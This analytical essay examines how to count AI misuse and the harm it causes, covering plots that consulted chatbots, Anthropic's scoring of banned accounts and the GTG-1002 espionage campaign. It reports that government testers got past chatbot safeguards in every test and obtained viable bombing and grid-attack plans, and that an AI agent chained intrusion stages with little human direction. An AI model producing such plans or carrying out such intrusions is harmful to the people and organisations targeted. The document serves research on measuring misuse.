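Even when a plot was certainly real, AI may have made no difference to it. Atherton and McGregor ask editors of the AI Incident Database to consider whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without what the AI system did or failed to do. If so, the case does not belong in the database. The system need not be the only or main cause, but a story in which AI merely appears, for instance because a suspect works for an AI company, does not qualify.

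After a completed harm, the editor knows the harm happened and has to imagine only what would have happened without the AI. After a stopped plot, the editor has to imagine both what would have happened if nobody had intervened and what would have happened if the plotter had also had no AI.

Estimating how much AI contributed to a stopped plot can quickly become guesswork. Let *p* be the chance that harm would have followed without the intervention, and *q* the chance that it would have followed without either the intervention or the AI. The AI's contribution is *p* − *q*. For a completed harm, *p* is 1, but for a stopped plot, editors have to estimate it. For a vague plot, one editor might put *p* at 0.10 and *q* at 0.07, giving a contribution of 0.03. Another equally sensible editor might put *p* at 0.20. The 0.10 difference between their estimates of *p* is more than three times the first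 editor's estimate of the AI's contribution.

The test is easier to apply to what the plotter had done by the time someone stopped him. The man who wants to defraud a retired teacher has a recording in her grandson's voice. Unless he is a gifted mimic, he almost certainly could not have made it without voice-cloning software, so AI contributed to that step whatever the bank clerk later did. The test gives a different result for his script, because swindlers wrote scripts like it long before chatbots existed. This approach also fits the database's rule on near harm, which requires that the system helped create the chain of events.

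The words "in substantially the same way" still leave room for argument. Suppose a chatbot saves a plotter three months of reading that he could have done without it. If he had carried out the attack, an editor might say the same event would have happened anyway, only later. The three months matter more when the plot was stopped, because in that time a friend might have noticed something or the police might have received a tip. Saving time can therefore be a real contribution, even when the information was available in any library.

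### Violent plots in which a chatbot was consulted

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), published by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a think tank in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. It also analyses twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. Thomas Renard and two colleagues left out propaganda, where they think AI use is already common, because they wanted to know whether the technology helps people prepare attacks.

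Eleven is a small number, and "involving" can mean many things. Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a second database, compiled by the newsletter Militant Wire, that sorts the uses of AI in the plots and attacks of 2025 by function. Plotters used AI to learn, for example about keeping their activities secret, to generate images of the attack, and to refine their tactics through conversation. Learning and refining could pass the but-for test if the plotter depended on the answers. An image of an attack would rarely pass, though it may be good evidence of what the plotter had in mind.

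According to the German broadcaster DW, the man suspected of starting the 2025 Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities and had asked it who was legally responsible for a fire caused by a fallen cigarette. Prosecutors can use both as evidence of his state of mind. Neither would help anyone light a fire, so a database of AI-assisted arson should leave him out, even though ChatGPT appears throughout the news coverage.

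The Montreal arrest with which Renard and colleagues open their article is much harder to judge. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, announced it in *Minor arrested on terrorism allegations* (2026), a news release of 21 August. Officers had begun investigating a few weeks earlier, after receiving intelligence from the FBI. They alleged that the suspect was planning an attack at a school in Montreal, had posted threatening messages, and had used artificial intelligence "in the potential planning of an attack". The release therefore leaves uncertain both whether he used AI and whether he was planning an attack.

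Press coverage dropped some of this caution. The headline of Rowe (2026), *FBI lead RCMP to arrest minor allegedly planning school attack using AI*, presents the planning as definite, though still alleged, when police had filed no charges. The details were still secret in late October, when ICCT published its analysis. The case would rank low on Nesser's scale of evidence, and nobody outside the investigation can say whether the suspect asked for a timetable, a manifesto or something worse. A coder should record AI use as alleged and leave its contribution undetermined.

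DW notes that security agencies often do not disclose how a suspect used AI, although an expert told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly include chat logs. Those logs make it easy to show that a suspect asked a chatbot a question, but they don't show what he already knew or what he did with the answer.

### The Red Fort attack

A completed attack shows that a plot was real, but it may not show whether AI mattered. On 10 November 2025 a car bomb killed people near the Red Fort in Delhi. India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) filed a 7,500-page chargesheet on 14 May 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *NIA* reports that, according to sources in the agency, members of a group linked to an offshoot of al-Qaida had used ChatGPT, YouTube and other digital platforms to make explosive devices.

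OECD's *AI Misused for Terror Engineering in Delhi Red Fort Blast* (2026) turns this into a strong causal claim. Its AI-written summary states that the misuse "directly contributed to a deadly vehicle-borne blast". But the queries it describes concerned rockets and explosive mixtures, and the weapon at the Red Fort was a vehicle bomb. The rocket research might have taught the group something about explosives in general, or it might equally have gone into a separate project that the group never used. The OECD's monitor classified the case as an incident, which is reasonable only if the research did teach the group something about explosives in general, or if testing the other devices counts as harm.

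Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies against extremist use of their services, also examined the attack. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports its finding that the group had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. "Before" is a safer word than "contributed" because it gives the order of events without implying what would have happened without ChatGPT.

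To apply the but-for test to the Red Fort case, an analyst would need to know which device the answers concerned, whether the group built it, and whether its members could have learned the same things from YouTube, which they allegedly also used. A trial may reveal some of this. Until then, the evidence supports only "AI used, contribution to the attack unproven." The deaths prove that the plot was real, but AI's part in it remains as uncertain as in many foiled plots.

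The test may also focus too narrowly on information. In Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, compares chatbots with "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who used social media to push strangers towards attacks. Dass thinks some lone attackers now turn to AI for that support, but he doesn't say it has replaced the human planners. A terrorism dataset would normally count a human virtual planner as a contributor even if he supplied no technical knowledge. An AI system that encouraged a wavering man for weeks could likewise pass the but-for test without telling him anything new. An investigator would need the whole conversation to judge that, not just the most alarming question in it.

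### Investigators who posed as plotters

Some of the most detailed attack plans that chatbots produced in 2026 went to government testers who did not intend to attack anything. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the investigative agency of the US Congress, how people could misuse commercial AI tools. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, describes how GAO staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring, using each for one scenario. Two tests concerned a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two an attack on the electrical grid.

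Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users without the companies' knowledge. All four systems produced plans in under 12 hours, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) confirmed through experts and its own research that the plans could work. Safeguards denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts in every test, but the investigators got around them each time. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the platforms combined it into a usable plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

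The exercise is good evidence of what a determined user could obtain, but it doesn't measure how many people try. It also provides a rare measurement of the time AI saved, which is relevant to the but-for test. However, GAO estimated that the work would take weeks or months without AI, and did not time a second group working without it.

None of the four tests was AI misuse, because nobody intended harm. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion, which begins "Had we been malicious actors and carried out the plans". That conclusion depends on both a motive the testers lacked and everything a plotter would still have to do after the conversation ends. Like other demonstrations without a victim, the exercise could at most count as an issue in the AI Incident Database and as a hazard for the OECD.

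When a safeguard suspended a GAO investigator's account, nothing in the conversation showed that the user was a civil servant. If the company never learned who the user was, its count of disrupted plotters could include the investigator. Kevin Walsh of GAO said the technology cannot currently work out the motive behind a question. A human reviewer who has only the same messages may not be able to either.

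In discussions with GAO, representatives of one company went through more than 300 of the agency's prompts. About a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third answers that steered the user towards something less harmful. Counting each refusal as a foiled attempt would therefore have added about a hundred foiled attempts by a fictional terrorist, even though the investigators still got what they wanted. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests, and Anthropic disputed the comparison between models.

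Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* announced a benchmark in which testers asked 27 models simple one-off questions. Around a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help, and open models without their safety controls complied with almost every request. ICCT's summary instead reports that a third of the *models* gave helpful responses, which is a different finding, since a third of all responses could come from nearly every model. Whichever is right, no plotter was involved, and the figures, like GAO's, are evidence of what AI systems will do when someone asks.

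A test can still affect how a coder judges real plots. Critics of stings often argue that the defendant was too inept to have carried out the plot without the FBI. That argument was stronger when an unskilled plotter needed a skilled accomplice, because accomplices are hard to find and may turn out to be informants. GAO's results suggest that he can now get a competent plan in an afternoon. He would still need materials, money and resolve, so ineptitude is still a reason to judge a plot less serious, but a weaker one than before.

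### Scoring 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, and tried to grade such cases instead of sorting them into serious and trivial. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user had done, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The analysis would miss anything left out of a summary.

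Each account then received an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100. The score combines the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed to the harm the person asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The researchers grouped the results into low, medium, high and critical risk.

The second component grades the but-for question, which is an improvement on a yes or no. The researchers could see what the model had written, which nobody outside the company could do for the Red Fort group. But ARiES adds this component to the other two, and an invented calculation shows the consequences of adding them. Suppose an analyst scores each component from 0 to 10, weights them equally, and counts only known impact. Anthropic's own scale differs.

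| Invented user | Threat | AI's contribution | Known impact | Multiplied (out of 1,000) | Added (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds working malware with AI; no victim known | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Amateur who defaces one website with a little help | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Gang that robs a company and uses AI only for chores | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |

Multiplying the scores ranks the malware builder below the amateur, even though his zero means only that nobody has found a victim. Adding them gives him 14 points and the amateur six. The real ARiES also allows for potential impact, so it might rate him higher still.

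The gang in the last row shows the drawback of adding the components. Its contribution score is a true zero, because AI added nothing to the robbery, yet addition ranks the gang first. Someone who wanted to know whether AI mattered would want a total of zero, which multiplication gives. Addition suits a security team deciding whom to investigate. For a count of harm or plots that AI made possible, the contribution component alone would be more useful.

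The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent, which moved the majority from the low tier to the medium one. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's shorter summary, cautiously describes the rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

The longer post goes further and says that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a rising share of riskier accounts cannot show that. If the first half of the sample had 100 riskier accounts out of 300 and the second half had 100 out of 178, the share would rise from 33 to 56 per cent with no change in the number of riskier users.

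The shift in requests towards tasks that come after a break-in is useful evidence, but it is only partly independent of the score, which gives some of its highest weights to activity inside a victim's network. Searches for valid accounts inside a network became 8.9 per cent more frequent, and help with phishing became 8.6 per cent less frequent. Lateral movement, from one machine to others in the same network, was the strongest marker of a high-risk user, but only 54 of the 832 accounts had asked for help with it. Preparation was still far more common, and 560 accounts had used the model to develop malware.

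A user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), as did the number of techniques used (0.27). The Chinese espionage group of November 2025 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users, but received the maximum score of 100. It stood out because its AI agent linked the stages of the attack with little human direction. Analysts who judge plotters by their competence, as many do with terrorists, could therefore underrate someone whose software does the skilled work.

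ARiES does not predict success, measure damage or establish intent. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces a program that can spread by itself from one computer to another. They want this case to score well above zero because the program is dangerous whatever the beginner intended. That makes sense for a company deciding where to add safeguards, but a count of foiled misuse should not include the case, because the beginner had no plot.

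## Accounts, campaigns and targets: what one entry stands for

The 832 cases that Guru and colleagues scored are accounts, and one account does not always correspond to one person. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives examples from Anthropic's 2026 threat report. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material for their own models. Two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, so one account could carry requests from many people who did not know they were using Claude. A lone hacktivist used stolen access keys, which would lead an investigator first to the keys' owner.

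If Anthropic simply counted accounts, the Alibaba operation would count for more than four times as much as the whole cyber study. A figure's label can also change as it passes from one publication to another. Anthropic published some of the study's results through Verizon's annual data breach report, which Mengesha and colleagues cite for 793 "threat actors" over a slightly shorter period. If some people held several accounts, 793 overstates the number of actors.

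A count of attempts can use at least six units:

- Request: one message or instruction to an AI system.
- Account: one login or access key.
- Actor: the person or group behind the misuse.
- Campaign: a connected series of acts by one actor with one purpose.
- Target: a person or organisation that the actor tries to harm.
- Victim: a target that the actor does harm.

Suppose the man who posed as a grandson calls 50 retired people, and three of them pay. He is one actor running one campaign, with accounts at two AI companies, 50 targets and three victims. Counting by target gives 47 failed attempts and three successes, while counting by campaign gives one success.

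### Where one incident ends and the next begins

In the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), START as a rule counts acts at the same place and time as one incident, and acts that differ in either as separate incidents. Four truck bombs that explode almost together in different parts of a city are four incidents. If gunmen attack police working at a bomb site the day after the bombing, START counts two. It counts one when militants shoot five guards at a refinery and then blow it up, or when hijackers shoot two policemen while holding a plane at an airport. When the sources give neither a time lag nor exact locations, START records one incident.

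Under this rule, the number of attacks depends on the number of places. Most datasets of foiled plots count plans instead, and mixing the two distorts success rates. Suppose the security services foil one plan to blow up nine airliners and miss another just like it. Half of the plans succeeded, but an analyst who took the completed attacks from a database with START's rule and the foiled ones from a list of plots would count nine successes and one failure, a success rate of 90 per cent.

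In 2014, START added a field that links the attacks in a coordinated event, which reduces the problem by letting users regroup the four truck bombs. If the press gives one casualty total for several attacks, coders use their judgement to divide it among the records in whole numbers. The death count in a single record may therefore be an estimate even when the total is exact.

Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have more freedom. Atherton and McGregor let them treat a coordinated campaign as one incident if the source presents it as a bounded operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. They usually prefer separate incidents when documents independently establish different victims, dates, countries or mechanisms. Editors may also record both a campaign and one event within it if that event is useful to find on its own, for example because it has its own date, victim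 or consequence. One news article can support both entries. Editors should not create an entry for every post, image, transaction or target just to increase the number of records.

If the police exposed the man's 50 calls and a newspaper also told the retired teacher's story in detail, the AIID could hold two entries for one campaign. Having both helps researchers find either story, but anyone who adds up the entries counts the teacher twice. Editors link the two as related incidents, but they use the same link for events that merely share an actor or a history of litigation, so the link alone does not show that one entry contains the other. A separate "part of" field would let users remove the overlap before they count.

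### One espionage campaign in six units

An analyst could count the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 in any of the six units. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) puts the targets at "roughly 30 entities" and says investigators validated "a handful of successful intrusions". Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that as many as four intrusions had succeeded.

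The table uses four successes among 30 targets.

| Unit | Number | Apparent success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Thousands at the peak, no total given | Unknown | How heavily did the group use the model, and how often did it refuse? |
| Account | Not given | Unknown | How much enforcement did the company need? |
| Actor | 1 group | 100% | How many groups are misusing AI in this way? |
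| Campaign | 1 | 100% | How often does such an operation get in somewhere? |
| Target | About 30 | About 13% | How likely is a chosen organisation to suffer a break-in? |
| Victim | Up to 4 organisations | 100% by definition | How many organisations need help? |

Someone who wants to know whether safeguards and network defences work should count targets. Someone planning how many investigators to hire should count actors or campaigns, because 30 break-in attempts by one group take much less work to trace than 30 by unrelated attackers. Requests and accounts are the easiest for a company to count, but they measure harm poorly.

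Even the 13 per cent depends on what "targeted" means. The group's human operators chose an organisation, the AI examined its network, and a person then had to approve any attempt to break in. The GTD's threshold excludes reconnaissance, so it would leave out any organisation for which nobody gave that approval. Anthropic's shorter announcement says the attackers attempted to infiltrate roughly thirty targets, which suggests that they tried to break into all of them. The full report uses only the word "targeted". If the attackers had tried to break into only ten, 40 per cent of those attempts would have succeeded.

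The success rate depends on what counts as success, too. The Wall Street Journal reported that the hackers stole sensitive information in only some of the successful intrusions, so the rate for completed espionage is probably lower than 13 per cent. The other 26 or so targets also do not amount to 26 attempts foiled by Anthropic. The company's bans may have interrupted some attempts, while other targets may have had good defences or no weakness that the software could find.

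A campaign with many targets almost always succeeds somewhere. If each of 30 organisations independently had a 13 per cent chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − (1 − 0.13)<sup>30</sup>, or more than 98 per cent. The real chances are not independent, because the group used the same tools throughout, but the effect is large enough that the conclusion still holds. A falling success rate per target also need not mean fewer victims. Suppose AI lets the group attack 60 organisations with half the chance of success at each. The rate drops below 7 per cent, but the expected number of victims is still about four.

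Anthropic uses "campaign" in two senses. Sometimes it means the whole operation, but Anthropic also writes that operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", which would make about thirty campaigns, one for each target. The shorter announcement says people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points "per hacking campaign". That could mean four to six decisions across the whole operation or, if each target counts as a campaign, up to about 180.

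Request counts are no more reliable. Anthropic originally announced that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Multiplying the first figure by the length of the attack would have given a total that was too high by a factor of hundreds or more.

Press reports sometimes inadvertently changed the unit from targets to breaches. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by describing research in which the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations". Counting every target as breached raises the success rate from 13 to 100 per cent.

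The AI Incident Database has one entry for the operation, Incident 1263, with 34 reports attached. MITRE ATT&CK also lists it as one campaign, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, against approximately 30 entities. If START's rule applied to computer intrusions, each organisation would be a separate place and the operation would count as about thirty incidents. The AIID's editors could in principle add entries for the successful break-ins, but Anthropic did not name the victims, and editors have no victim, date or location on which to base separate entries. Anthropic's discretion, which may well be proper, is therefore partly why the operation is counted as one incident.

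Place is also harder to define online than in a city. In another case from Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals linked to a group called ShinyHunters broke into one supplier and, within about 34 hours, had dumped access tokens (digital keys) for more than 40 of its corporate customers. This could count as one incident at the supplier or more than 40 at the customers. A database should probably record one incident and list the customers in a victims field, because the attackers only had to break in once.

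### What outsiders doubted

Most criticism of the GTG-1002 report concerned the claim that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and how little outsiders could check. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the first complaint, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* asked whether Anthropic had really discovered and stopped a largely autonomous attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained that the report left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces intruders leave. He added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" for which detection methods already existed. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements.

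The reply answers part of the complaint. Those firms can look for the intruders, but a database editor or an academic still cannot confirm the thirty targets or the four break-ins, because Anthropic is the only public source for both figures.

Jen Easterly, former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene and how reliable the results were. Her questions show that the 80 to 90 per cent figure also lacks a clear unit. Anthropic derived it from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. In its two worked examples, the AI spent between one and six hours on a stage while a person spent between two and 20 minutes. That puts the AI's share of the time somewhere between 86 and 99 per cent, but the human share would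 be far larger if measured by critical decisions, because people approved each escalation.

The percentage also leaves out the preparation. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the software framework around Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He estimated that without AI the operation would have needed a team of about ten. That estimate is probably more useful for judging what AI contributed, though it comes from the same source and nobody has tested it.

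When it is uncertain who was responsible, the count of actors is less reliable than the count of targets. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state hackers, similar targets, and activity limited to weekday office hours. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could have used their own, and suggested that they wanted to be noticed. The Chinese Embassy in Washington said that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China. If Anthropic had wrongly merged two groups, the number of actors would double but the number of targets would stay the same.

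None of these critics disputed that somebody had misused Claude to attack organisations. An editor can reasonably keep the entry, attribute the figures to Anthropic, and leave the 80 to 90 per cent figure out of any field readers might use to compare cases.

### Twelve entries and thousands of harms

An entry can also stand for a very large number of events, as Mengesha and colleagues found in a case study of chatbots and self-harm. The harm in that case was unintended, with the possible exception of some chatbot characters that people seem to have designed to promote harm. The case is still relevant here because the same databases hold the misuse cases.

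The researchers used a language model to find AIID entries in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users who sought support, and to estimate how many harms each entry stood for. It found two entries for 2024, each an individual case, and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries stood for an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harms.

Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories describing a pattern. Almost the whole total came from two of the composite stories, a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Such entries may become rarer, because the database's current rules class aggregate reports as issues.

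The OECD's monitor gave 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, three cases remained, in which four people were harmed. The researchers then estimated the total themselves, using OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use. The growth from 2024 to 2025 varies greatly with the unit counted.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
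| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| OECD monitor entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Separate cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated US conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated US conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |

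The last two rows count conversations, most of which would never become news. The counts depend on assumptions, for example that users of other chatbots behave like ChatGPT's users, but they are still the most useful result. The estimated share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent while the total number of bad conversations rose, and a chart of AIID entries could not have shown either change.

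Deciding which entries match also takes judgement. The researchers measured agreement between human raters using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.68 for the chatbot question and 0.56 for a question on driverless cars. The language model agreed with the raters slightly more than they agreed with one another, but with so few raters this was only a rough check.

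### A fixed form for the question

To stop such units from shifting unnoticed, Mengesha and colleagues put every question in the same form, which they call SORT. It has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. They then ask how many such events happen in that period among the subjects who meet the opportunity. For the espionage case, the question would be how many of the organisations that GTG-1002 targeted suffered a break-in in September 2025, and the answer is up to four of about thirty.

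They also apply the form to a common type of misuse, asking how many US residents exposed to online investment scams that use AI-generated video, images or voices lose money per calendar year.

The AIID had 13 matching entries for 2024 and 21 for 2025. The 21 entries represented between 23 and 970,166 harms, a range too wide to use. The FBI's complaints centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from about 48,000 the year before. Around 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The count is surely too low, since victims often can't tell whether AI was used. About 62,000 complaints involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with synthetic media, but nobody knows how many of those scammers used it. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complain to an official body or a Better Business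 Bureau, a consumer complaints organisation. Correcting for that gives about 1.24 million victims of this type of cryptocurrency fraud in 2025.

The number of victims in one year is therefore between 4,400 and more than a million. The opportunity part of the question is even harder to answer, because it requires knowing how many people scammers approached, including those who hung up or deleted the message. The researchers found no usable figure. They thought exposure was more likely than not growing faster than losses, which would mean that people were getting better at spotting the scams, but they classified the question as unanswerable on current evidence.

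Exposure means ordinary use, such as miles driven, when measuring accidents, and attempts when measuring misuse. Researchers therefore need a count of attempts to calculate how often misuse succeeds, and that count has to use the same unit as the count of harms. For example, dividing the number of defrauded people by the number of scam campaigns gives the average number of victims per campaign, which can be greater than one and is not a success rate.

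Failed attempts that happen to be reported are not a good substitute. In Verizon's data on large financial firms, 87 per cent of incidents were confirmed breaches in one year and 96 per cent in the next. Across financial firms of all sizes, the shares were 28 and 34 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues think the figures for large firms mostly reflect what gets reported, because such firms usually deal with unsuccessful attacks themselves.

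### Users, accounts and the missing rate

An analyst who wants to know how common attempted misuse is, rather than how often it succeeds, needs the number of attempts per user. Companies publish some of the user counts this requires. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected from OpenAI and other sources. OpenAI has also published a per-user rate, though not for misuse. In October 2025 it said that around 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable figure for Gemini.

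Driverless cars have fuller data, so researchers can estimate incident rates. American rules require companies to report certain crashes, and an industry association publishes the miles driven. With some interpolation, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that reported incidents fell from about nine to about five per million miles between 2024 and 2025, even though the number of incidents almost doubled.

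For misuse, the first missing figure is the number of actors. Anthropic's 832 accounts are only some of the accounts it banned, so dividing them by the company's users would give a meaningless rate. A total of all banned accounts would be better only if the company also said what the bans were for and how many people or groups were behind them. Suppose a company with 100 million weekly users bans 5,000 accounts for fraud in a year, or five accounts per 100,000 weekly users. If one operator held 3,500 of those accounts and a different person held each of the other 1,500, there were 1,501 actors, or about 1.5 per 100,000 weekly users.

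User figures also need more detail. A weekly total leaves out people who used the service only in other weeks, so it cannot simply serve as the denominator for a year's bans. Users of a consumer chatbot are also a different population from people who reach a model through a programming tool, as GTG-1002 did, or through another company's product. A person with accounts at three AI companies is counted three times if an analyst adds the companies' totals, and so is a fraudster banned by all three.

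Companies would also have to say what they counted as an attempt, since a rate that includes every refused question about bank security is hardly comparable with one that requires a plan and a target. They could publish a figure modelled on OpenAI's 0.15 per cent, such as the share of weekly users whose conversations show a plan to defraud an identifiable person. It would be less reliable than OpenAI's figure, because fraudsters and spies have good reason to hide what they want the answers for, while people who seek support have a reason to describe their situation truthfully.

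## Detection bias: cases known only because someone stopped them

An AI company can publish only the misuse it notices, and it usually steps in when it does, so its published cases describe people it caught. This is a form of detection bias, which distorts a count because people notice and report some cases more readily than others.

Suppose criminals begin *N* plots with AI in a year and outsiders foil a share *f* of them. The public learns of each foiled plot with probability *r*. The remaining plots succeed, and somebody notices the harm from each and links it to AI with probability *a*. On average, the public record will contain *N* × *f* × *r* foiled plots and *N* × (1 − *f*) × *a* completed ones.

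If there are 100 plots, with *f* = 0.2, *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.05, outsiders foil 20 of them, and the public hears about 10 of those. The other 80 succeed, but only four are recorded as AI misuse. Foiled plots therefore make up 10 of the 14 recorded cases, or 71 per cent, although 80 per cent of all plots succeeded.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Foiled plots in the record | Completed plots in the record | Total | Share that looks foiled | Real share foiled |
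|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | 14 | 71% | 20% |
| Defenders foil twice as many plots (*f* = 0.4) | 20 | 3 | 23 | 87% | 40% |
| Interceptors publish every foiled plot (*r* = 1) | 20 | 4 | 24 | 83% | 20% |
| Investigators link twice as many harms to AI (*a* = 0.1) | 10 | 8 | 18 | 56% | 20% |
| Criminals start twice as many plots (*N* = 200) | 20 | 8 | 28 | 71% | 20% |

Better defences raise the recorded total from 14 to 23, even though the number of plots did not rise and 20 fewer succeeded. A newspaper could report this as a 64 per cent rise in AI misuse. Publishing every foiled plot gives almost the same record as foiling twice as many, so a reader can't tell whether a company got better at stopping criminals or became more willing to disclose the plots it foiled.

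The ratio of foiled to completed plots in the record equals the real ratio multiplied by *r*/*a*, where *r* is the share of foiled plots that get recorded and *a* is the share of completed plots that do. For example, if the real ratio is 20 to 80 and *r* is ten times *a*, the recorded ratio is 10 to 4. If *r* and *a* were equal, the record would show the right ratio even if it missed most cases. Defences look better than they are when *r* is larger than *a*, and worse when it is smaller.

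The model leaves out plots that failed because the perpetrator made a mistake or lost interest, and these are probably the hardest to detect. It also gives every plot the same chance of discovery, which the evidence from terrorism shows is unrealistic.

### Plot attrition in terrorism

A terrorism dataset that includes only attacks has an *r* of zero. Its *a* is close to 1, at least where the press is free, because the news media report explosions and shootings. It may count attacks accurately, but it omits every plot that derailed before launch. Researchers use the term "plot attrition" for both the tendency of plots to derail and the share that do.

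In his University of Oslo lecture, Nesser gives estimates from work with Thomas Hegghammer, another specialist in plots. They compared attacks in the Global Terrorism Database with plot datasets covering at least 15 years, merging sequential attacks so that the units matched. Average yearly attrition, the share of plots foiled, was about 50 per cent in Europe and 75 per cent in the United States. These rates work out to one foiled plot for every attack in Europe, although Nesser's text says roughly two, and three for every attack in the United States. For his later dataset, *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* gives a figure of 58.2 per cent, which implies 1.4 foiled plots for every attack.

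Attrition seems to be high elsewhere too. Israel reported 70 per cent for Palestinian suicide bombings in the early 2000s, and a Norwegian study put it at nearly 85 per cent for jihadist plots in Jordan. Both figures depend on what the security services were willing to disclose.

Nesser finds that attrition varies between countries and over time, so a researcher can't estimate the number of plots by multiplying attacks by a constant. Britain foils 74 per cent of its jihadist plots and France 41 per cent. If 100 plots began in each country, Britain would suffer 26 attacks and France 59, and people who counted only attacks would look for something in French society that made it more than twice as attractive a target. Nesser notes that people cite France's approach to integration as an explanation, but that Britain, which has a very different approach, also has a very high frequency of plots.

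The foiling rates could suffer from detection bias, because they count only publicly known foiled plots. If British authorities disclosed every foiled plot and French authorities only half, France's real foiling rate would be about 58 per cent instead of 41. The gap would disappear only if French authorities disclosed about one in four. That seems unlikely, so Britain probably foils a larger share of plots, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

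Trends in completed attacks can mislead in the same way, by suggesting that a threat is subsiding when the number of plots remains high. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the American military academy at West Point, Islamic State terrorists carried out half as many attacks in Europe in 2018 as in 2017, yet Europe saw more jihadist plots than in any year before 2015. One of these plots led police in the Netherlands to arrest seven men for planning to attack a public event with automatic guns and grenades while a car bomb went off elsewhere.

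### Which plots get through

Police foil some kinds of plot more often than others. Nesser cites a 2016 study by his institute in which lone attackers went undetected in 57 per cent of cases and groups in 26 per cent. People in groups have to talk to one another, and any of them may be an informant or have a worried relative. If lone attackers and groups each began 100 plots, 57 lone attacks and 26 group attacks would go ahead. Lone attackers would account for 69 per cent of the attacks but only half of the plots. Nesser's dataset has a similar pattern, in which attacks trend towards small operations by individuals while foiled plots show that networks kept planning large ones.

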